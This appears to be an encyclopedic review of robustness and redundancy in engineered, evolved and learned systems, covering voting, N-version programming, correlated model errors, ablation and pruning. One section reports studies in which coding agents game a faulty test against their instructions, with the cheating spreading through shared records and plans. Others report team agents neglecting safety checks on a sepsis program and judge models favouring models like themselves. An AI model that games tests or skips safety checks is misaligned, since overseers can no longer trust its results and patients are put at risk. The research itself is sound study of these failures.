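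Both types had the same mutations and spark probabilities, and differed only in whether rare sparks counted in every generation or only when they occurred. A disturbance can therefore be part of a system's environment and still influence selection too little to preserve a defence against it. In another variant, with evenly spread sparks, Zhou and colleagues found that the forests developed a regular grid of firebreaks and almost never suffered large losses.

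Learned systems can show a similar pattern. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied the effect of longer pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. They took versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining and trained each one further to follow instructions. Before this further training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was 2 to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion version on several tests, and about level with a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion.

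Springer and colleagues also trained much smaller models and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage after longer pretraining. Pretraining rewards accurate predictions from the model's exact parameters, and does not directly reward accuracy when those parameters change. The highly optimised forest lost its protection against misplaced trees in much the same way. But the researchers did not see the decline in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens, so the result may not apply to larger models at the amounts of training that developers use.

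These cases suggest that the disturbances that influenced selection matter more than whether a system was engineered, evolved or learned. Still, the three processes tend to expose systems to different disturbances. Lineages of organisms constantly face mutations. Developers can copy a trained network exactly, so ordinary use doesn't test whether it would work with slightly different parameters. Engineers can also prepare for a disturbance that has never happened, such as a flood higher than any on record, whereas evolution responds only to what has affected survival. Developers of learned systems can prepare for such disturbances too, but only by including them in training or testing.

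A system can be robust to disturbances it has never been exposed to, because protection against one disturbance can also help with another. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) describes the view that organisms' tolerance to mutation may be a by-product of selection for tolerance to changes in the environment. Similarly, the risk-averse split between the two regions helped with a reversal that its designer had not considered.

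### Criticism of the general theory

Carlson and Doyle later made the stronger claim, in *Complexity and robustness* (2002), that intricate structure and a mixture of robustness and fragility are inevitably linked, and are not accidents of evolution or engineering. The forest model doesn't establish this for every system, because its area is fixed and land used for firebreaks cannot hold trees. The two-region example likewise has a fixed budget. When an improvement requires no sacrifice elsewhere, as when a programmer corrects a mistake in a calculator, a system can become more robust to one disturbance without becoming more fragile to another.

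Some trade-offs seem unavoidable. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, give analytical and numerical evidence that large networks with linear dynamics, where each part responds in proportion to its inputs, can't have the best possible performance and also be as robust as possible to changes in their connections. Exposing the design process to more disturbances would help the designer of such a network choose a better compromise but would not remove the conflict. This evidence does not show whether complex nonlinear systems face an equally strict limit.

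*Degeneracy*, an article on robustness in biology, points out that a component added to increase robustness may protect a system against some conditions while making it vulnerable to others. Selection can still favour the component if the conditions it guards against are more frequent or do more damage. This supports the idea that robustness and fragility often grow together, though the article says that new weaknesses arise only sometimes.

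Newman and colleagues object that the theory assumes designers care only about average yield. In their forest model, a risk-averse designer can avoid the largest fires with little loss of average yield. Large fires therefore result from the choice of objective as well as from optimisation. This is a serious objection to any claim that efficient design always leads to rare disasters, though risk-averse designs may still have other weaknesses.

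The model also fits real fires poorly. Newman and colleagues calculated that the number of fires larger than a given size should fall as that size to the power −3/2, so a tenfold increase in size makes such fires about 32 times rarer. In real data the power is about −1/2, which makes them only about three times rarer. Carlson and Doyle had already said that their model was not meant to represent real forests, and considered the distribution of fire sizes the least important feature of their theory.

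Many real systems also have no single designer. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided the forest among self-interested owners. As the number of owners grew, the firebreaks matched the pattern of sparks less closely and the forest became more uniform. It still remained fairly robust, partly because neighbouring owners ended up cooperating.

Testing the theory outside such models is difficult. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) varied the parameters of three models of cell division to see which mechanisms were robust and which were fragile. They connect the fragile ones with the targets of drugs in cancer trials, so the analysis may be useful. But nearly any complicated system is more sensitive to some changes than to others. To show that optimisation caused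 the pattern, researchers would need to compare optimised systems with similar unoptimised ones, as Carlson and Doyle did with random forests, and predict beforehand which disturbances would do the most harm.

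## Redundancy between components, voting and shared errors

Engineers often add spare parts so that a system keeps working when a part fails, even though the spares look wasteful if only average performance counts. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a reliable machine from logic gates that each occasionally give a wrong output. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarise his finding that enough redundancy can push the probability of error towards zero. The gates that compare the copies can fail too, so von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of many lines and repeatedly restored agreement among them. His result requires gates that fail rarely enough and independently of each other.

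### Majority voting and common-cause failure

In the simplest design, three components do the same job and the system uses the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each component fails with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three fail, which has probability p³. The total is

3p² − 2p³.

If p is 1%, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time, or 34 times less often than a single component. If p is above 50%, voting makes the system worse.

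The calculation changes if some failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut or a mistake in a design that all three components use. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Suppose each component still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of its failures hit all three at once. The shared failures alone stop the system 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures, at 0.9% per component, add about 0.024%.

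| Design | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 1% | 1% |
| Majority of three | 0.030% | 0.124% |
| Majority of five | 0.001% | 0.101% |

Shared failures account for only a tenth of the failures in a single component but about four-fifths of those in the three-part system. Adding two more components barely lowers the failure rate, because it cannot fall below 0.1% however many copies are used. Still, the three-part system fails one-eighth as often as a single component, so voting can be worthwhile even when errors are partly shared.

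### A million steps without an error

Even rare errors add up in long tasks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. A majority vote among three answers would still leave about 310 wrong moves.

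The MAKER system splits the task so that each call to the language model chooses a single move. The model receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the request until one answer has k more votes than any other. Before counting votes, it discards responses that are very long or wrongly formatted, because the model's reasoning has often gone wrong in them.

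To find the chance that the right answer wins, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to a single wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. This factor is the same for every such pair of sequences, so

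chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of completing the whole task without an error is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. The table gives the results for p = 99% and 1,048,575 steps.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of no error in the task | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
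| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more votes and turns probable failure into near-certain success. At the same accuracy, a task with a thousand times as many steps needs a lead only about 1.5 votes larger, so the total number of votes grows just a little faster than the number of steps.

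This depends on splitting the task finely. If each call had to return 1,000 moves, it would get them all right only 0.004% of the time, so a vote would rarely include two correct responses. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the task would then cost about 23,000 times as much.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues compared the error rates and prices of several models on a sample of moves. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. It made few enough errors that requiring a three-vote lead on each move gave an estimated 95% chance of success. The system solved the puzzle without an error, using more than 3.1 million calls because every move needed at least three votes. Very few moves needed more than three, so the extra votes added little to the cost. They estimate that the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other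 commercial models, including those with lower error rates.

However, the errors were not fully independent. Before the run, the model attempted 10,000 sampled moves twice and got none wrong both times. But over the full million moves, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than they would have been if errors were independent, at least when the researchers accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such responses removed some of these double errors. About one in ten responses longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones.

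One move took 18 votes to settle. In Meyerson and colleagues' sample responses, both wrong answers came from reading a list of disks in the wrong direction, which made the bottom disk on a peg seem to be the top one. The two answers gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, which split the wrong votes and probably helped the right answer win.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Suppose that at one step the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. If voting stops when one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins 23% of the time. If the required lead is ten, it wins less than 2% of the time. Requiring a larger lead therefore makes failure at that step more likely, and one such step is enough to ruin the task.

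The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy, every step had one right answer, and a short ordinary program could have solved the puzzle. In a preliminary test, they had the model split up multiplication problems itself. Voting raised its success rate to 100% for five-digit numbers and to 95% for six-digit numbers. Nobody yet knows how many important tasks can be divided into steps this small and clear.

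### Independently written programs

In MAKER, one model answers the same question many times. In *N-version programming*, an older method, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the programs vote. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and has mostly been used in safety-critical systems, because writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one.

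Spare copies of a machine part protect against wear because they usually wear out at different times, but copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that success with redundant hardware therefore does not show that redundant software will work. Programs written by separate teams might contain different mistakes, but this had to be tested.

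In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions of one program. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that people at two universities wrote the versions independently and that each version was extremely reliable by itself. But they found substantially more inputs on which more than one version failed than independence would predict. The engineer Jack Ganssle notes that each version went through a million tests. He quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that the assumption of independent errors "does not hold", a conclusion they limited to the one problem they had studied.

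This could happen even if the programmers worked separately and never copied each other, because some inputs are harder for every team. Suppose that each program fails on half of the hardest 1% of inputs and on 0.5% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is about 1%. On a hard input, a majority of three programs fails half the time, just as a single program does. The vote therefore fails on about 0.5% of all inputs, rather than the 0.03% expected if the programs failed independently.

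### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment again with writing many versions of the same program. Developers also use one model to check another, or ask several models and take the most common answer. These methods work best when the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models and four answer options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models,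 even when their companies and architectures differed. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the overlap among accurate models, since they would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

High accuracy by itself makes models agree, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for it:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

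The chance term is the agreement expected between two independent models with the same accuracies. By this measure too, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers without seeing the correct answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

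Choosing a checker from another family of models seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open models from five families. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

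Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Replacing one with a more different model that has the same error rate, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, reduces this to 3.3%. But if the replacement accepts 15% of false claims, the figure is 4.3%, slightly higher than for the original pair.

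The actual results were similar. Gorbett and colleagues judged each claim with simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared acceptance was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as which family it came from. They also cite Kohli (2026), in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

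A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of the models was correct on 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote often went to that option.

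Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The average model scored about 75%, and the vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, so someone who did not know which model was best would have gained from voting. But the vote did far worse than 15 independent models with the same average accuracy, which would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. Some causes of the shared errors are easy to identify. Several of the hardest questions concerned a document that the models had not received or a court ruling too recent for their training data.

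The evidence from forecasting that models share errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who knew nothing about the subject and answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

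### Cheating that spreads between agents

The models discussed so far worked separately, but agents in a team usually read each other's work, which can create new shared errors.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that each included one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. Among agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% when they could open a record of their teammates' work that showed a cheat marked as accepted.

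This change would defeat a majority vote. If three agents cheat independently 7% of the time, most of them cheat in 1.4% of cases. With the same model and the same rule, if all three have seen the accepted cheat and each cheats 94% of the time, most of them cheat in 99% of cases.

Agents with an empty record were much more likely to be the first to cheat when the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

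Catching the cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat, which the reviewer had rejected in nearly every case. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, and they also seem to treat acceptance as permission. Vaid's experiments support both explanations.

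He also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the habit did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate test, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

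Honest warnings helped more than rejection did. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. A single warning was less effective if the cheat had already been recorded as accepted. In that case 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had been recorded without a label. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a team's vulnerability depends heavily on its model.

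Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, instead began with small open models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on exploitable tests. They showed these models' code to other models as examples. After seeing three to ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 52% to 85% of new tasks, and Claude Opus 5 on 15% to 17%. GPT-5.5 cheated on fewer than 1% in its first attempt. But when that attempt failed and it could revise its code after seeing the test results, it cheated on 15% of tasks with three examples and 25% with ten.

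The cheating also spread through shared memory and written plans. When a cheating model wrote the plan, every other model that Hu and colleagues tested as a programmer sometimes cheated, while plans from an honest version of the same model led to almost no cheating.

A simple formula describes when cheating grows along a chain of agents that learn from each other's passing code. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs are cheats, and each agent sees k of them. It then sees a cheat with probability of about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly after seeing none. The share of cheats among the next agent's passing programs is about kθx/u, so cheating grows if

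kθ/u > 1.

With five examples and a 5% chance of copying, cheating halves at each step if agents honestly solve half their tasks. If they solve only a tenth, it multiplies by 2.5 at each step. Hard tasks are more dangerous because fewer honest solutions dilute the cheats. In line with this, Hu and colleagues found that cheating persisted or grew in several chains on hard tasks, even after the original cheating model had left. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted it.

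### Agents that check less in a team

Agents can also fail together when each leaves the same check to another. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. If nine agents each had an independent 50% chance of running a safety check, at least one would run it in 511 of 512 cases. That probability falls if each agent becomes less likely to check because it has only part of the job.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

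With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most 5 points for two less capable models. More capable models did not always show larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models.

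The teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix the problem. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the average difference between single agents and teams in the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but not proof. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and the model that labelled them had access to how well each program had performed, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the gap less well.

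Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. The document alone did not make agents test more, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of the system.

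A similar arrangement worked when teams based on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. An independent ethics lead alone raised the teams' scores for ethical behaviour above those of a single agent. All the teams used Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

### What makes redundancy real

The number of components is a poor measure of how well they protect each other, so a designer needs to ask what could make several of them wrong at once. Two models from different companies may both be wrong because they lack the same document, while a model and an exact test of the result are less likely to fail for the same reason. Separate agents should also commit to their answers before they see each other's work.

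Designers can sometimes detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Models trained to be consistent make mostly errors of this kind.

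Small steps help because people or programs can check each one before a mistake spreads. But these checks are enough only if correct steps guarantee a correct result, as a million correct moves do in the Towers of Hanoi. In the sepsis task, eight well-written modules could still form a program that missed dying patients, and dividing up the work made it less likely that anyone would notice. In such tasks, somebody must be responsible for testing the combined result.

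Finally, the other components should not be trained to satisfy the checker. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 100 different bad answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. As with any optimised proxy, training that rewards acceptance can make the agent's errors coincide with the checker's, even if they were independent at the start.

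Hu and colleagues' results support keeping the checker separate from the original score. Programmer models cheated less when they reviewed their own code, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate verifiers blocked most of the cheats, but most verifiers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the exploitable tests, because they then had the same misleading evidence that had rewarded the cheating. The strictest verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions.

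## Redundancy inside trained networks

Engineers create redundancy on purpose when they combine several programs, models or agents. A single trained network may also contain redundancy that nobody designed. Researchers look for it using *ablation*: they switch off one part of a network while it runs and measure how the network's output changes. To switch the part off, they replace its output with zeros, its average value, or the output it gave on an unrelated text.

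### The Hydra effect

In a transformer language model, each layer adds its output to a running total. The network turns the final total into a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each part contributes directly to a logit. If a part contributes 0.5 to the logit of the right word, removing it should lower that logit by 0.5 if nothing else changes. If the logit falls by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the network have made up the other 0.3.

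McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a player is known for. When they removed an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier words, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the model's top-scoring word also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

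This is surprising because a model in ordinary use never loses a layer, so protecting against that loss seems to waste parameters. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout, which other researchers had suggested as the cause, cannot explain the redundancy here. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would make backups useful at that stage.

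They also describe two very different mechanisms that could produce the same measurement. A later part might be a spare that starts working when an earlier part stops. Or it might always cancel some of the earlier part's contribution, so removing the earlier part also removes the cancellation.

### Partial and noisy compensation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, from several families of models and tested the models on general text. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the removal. The amount of compensation for the same head varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved without the head.

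By their rough estimate, about 30% of the compensation came from a rescaling step just before the network calculates its logits, which divides the running total by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, of which a head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other part of the network has taken over the head's job.

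Some of the rest came from a few neurons that normally cancel part of what a head adds. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. These neurons differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that the compensation probably has no single clear explanation. They also warned that some of it may be a by-product of forcing a network into states that never occur in normal use.

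### The counterweight account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that there is a single explanation after all. They think later parts of the network oppose the signal before anyone removes it, and deletion only releases that opposition. Deletion alone cannot show this because it compares only two states, so they varied the signal gradually.

They gave four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of statements that differed in one fact, so that one was true and the other false. The models had to answer "True" or "False". In each model, they identified one or two core neurons that did most to determine the verdict, and set them to a series of values. On their scale, a dose λ of +1 is the neuron's normal value, and −1 is its value for the opposite statement. At 0, halfway between, the neuron carries no information about the verdict. The contribution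 of a later unit r to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ_r is how strongly the unit responds to them. A unit is a *counterweight* if γ_r is negative, so that its contribution rises as the core signal weakens, and a *relay* if γ_r is positive, so that it passes the signal on.

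If own_r is 0.2 and γ_r is −0.5, the unit contributes −0.3 normally and +0.2 when the signal is gone. The unit acts as a counterweight, responding in proportion to every small change in the signal. It could be mistaken for a backup that had switched on if only these two states were compared, but a switch would produce a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 *directions*, which are neurons or similar units that each push the running total in one fixed direction. Of these, 68 followed the law with a slope reliably different from zero, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two other doses, depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper for units that the network's weights connected more closely to the core neurons, which supports the idea that the response is built into the network before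 any deletion.

They then tested the law in GPT-2 Small, on a task whose main heads other researchers had already identified. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text ends at "John gives a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *Name-mover* heads copy the right name. The earlier researchers had labelled several later heads as backups because they seemed to take over when the name movers were removed. Seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five of them had been labelled backups. The strongest by far was a head already known to suppress whichever word the model is about to predict.

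This evidence is narrower than the claim. The main experiments used one task with a one-word answer. They tested only units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the 52 to 16 split may not hold for other units. Results at the two test doses, which lay between the fitted doses, show that the response is smooth but do not rule out a gentle curve. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The GPT-2 check covered only ten heads in one small model.

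### Backups and counterweights in the same network

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, interpret the same GPT-2 task in terms of dormant backups. When they removed the three name movers, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups were partly compensating for the removed heads.

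The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ahmad and colleagues count any unit with a negative slope as a counterweight, even if it already helps the right answer. The backup heads helped a little from the start and helped more as more name movers disappeared, which fits a built-in response that grows in proportion to what is lost. But a head that goes from helping a little to helping a lot has done more than stop opposing the right answer.

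Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found both kinds of response on this task and measured how they change with model size. They removed heads worth 0.5 logits from six Pythia models. The smallest (410 million parameters) fully compensated for the loss, while the largest (12 billion) still lost 0.38 logits. One reason is that the small model normally suppresses the right name by about 1.1 logits and can release that suppression to compensate, while the large model suppresses it by only about 0.2.

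In a second test, Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits and then stopped selected backup heads from adjusting. This raised the largest model's loss from 0.58 to 0.88, so its backup heads had still been making up for some of the damage, but not most of it.

The observation behind the Hydra effect is sound, since removing a part of a network often does less harm than its direct contribution suggests. The claim that networks repair themselves is less well supported. Error correction means detecting a mistake and restoring the right result, and none of these experiments shows a network detecting that a part is missing. When the compensation comes from a later part no longer cancelling some of the removed part's output, nothing has been restored. For example, if a head adds 1 to the output and causes a later part to subtract 0.7, its net contribution is 0.3, so removing it lowers the output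 by only 0.3.

Backups preserve a useful ability, but they need not exist for that purpose. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several layers may be able to do the same job, and that a later layer does it only if earlier layers haven't already done it. They also mention some kinds of attention head that do not seem to have backups.

Redundancy of this kind is hard to find by testing parts one at a time. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part until the main part fails. A tester who removed the main part and the backup separately might conclude that neither mattered much.

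### Neurons and weights without a spare

Some parts of a network have little backup. In the true-or-false task, a single neuron in Llama-3-8B carried 53% of the model's preference for the right verdict. In each of the other three models, a pair of neurons carried 54% to 57%. Ahmad and colleagues measured these shares by replacing the neurons' values with those from the opposite statement, which probably disturbs the verdict more than deleting the neurons would.

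Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for small sets of neurons whose loss would disable a whole model. They added noise to an input text, ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed, and silenced them in that order. They stopped when *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

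Across 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters, silencing as few as three neurons was enough to make performance collapse. In Gemma-7B, it raised perplexity from about 10 to more than 10²¹. The collapse came suddenly as more neurons were silenced. When asked for the capital of France, one 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one critical neuron silenced, 46% with two and 0.0005% with three.

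Random damage would almost never reveal this weakness. In a model with about 1.1 billion neurons, the chance that three random failures hit one particular set of three neurons is about one in 2 × 10²⁶. A search can find such a set quickly, just as it can find adversarial examples that random testing would miss.

Some models depend on *super weights*, which are individual parameters whose removal sharply raises perplexity. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set previously identified super weights to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B. A multiple-choice test can miss most of this damage. On science questions with four answer options, OLMo-1B's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 27.0%, close to guessing, but OLMo-7B's fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

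In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues selected the largest weights instead, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or this simpler method may have missed them. The most important weights were also poor candidates for training. Training only the largest weights in the OLMo models reduced accuracy to chance. In OLMo-1B, training an equal number of random weights in the same kind of layer improved accuracy slightly.

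Safety behaviour can similarly depend on a small share of a model's parameters, and it can weaken when someone trains the model further, according to research reviewed by Canale. He cautions that this shows how much influence a few parameters can have, not that a behaviour occupies a fixed number of them. Good average performance after changes to the parameters is therefore weak evidence that the safety training has survived, and developers need to test for it separately.

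### Pruning and lower precision

Developers routinely discard information from their networks to make them cheaper to run. *Pruning* sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. *Quantisation* stores weights less precisely, for example in 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values.

Two recent studies measured how much accuracy models lose when pruned. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) pruned 30% of each model, applied a recovery step, and averaged accuracy over several benchmarks. *ACE-Compression* (2026) used exam questions and a harsher form of pruning that sets two of every four weights to zero.

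| Model | Source | Original accuracy | 4-bit weights | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* | 61.7% | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* | 64.2% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | *ACE-Compression* | 88.2% | 87.0–87.7% | 63.1% |
| Llama-70B | *ACE-Compression* | 67.5% | 63.2–66.6% | 44.9% |

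Networks tolerate a small error in every weight much better than the loss of half their weights. The smaller models' accuracy barely changed with 8-bit weights.

An average measure such as perplexity can still hide the loss of a particular ability. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned 30% of GPT-2's neurons, chosen by the size of their weights. All 26 heads known to take part in the Mary-and-John task remained, but the model preferred the right name only 17.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. It nevertheless had better perplexity than a version with random heads removed (75 against 140).

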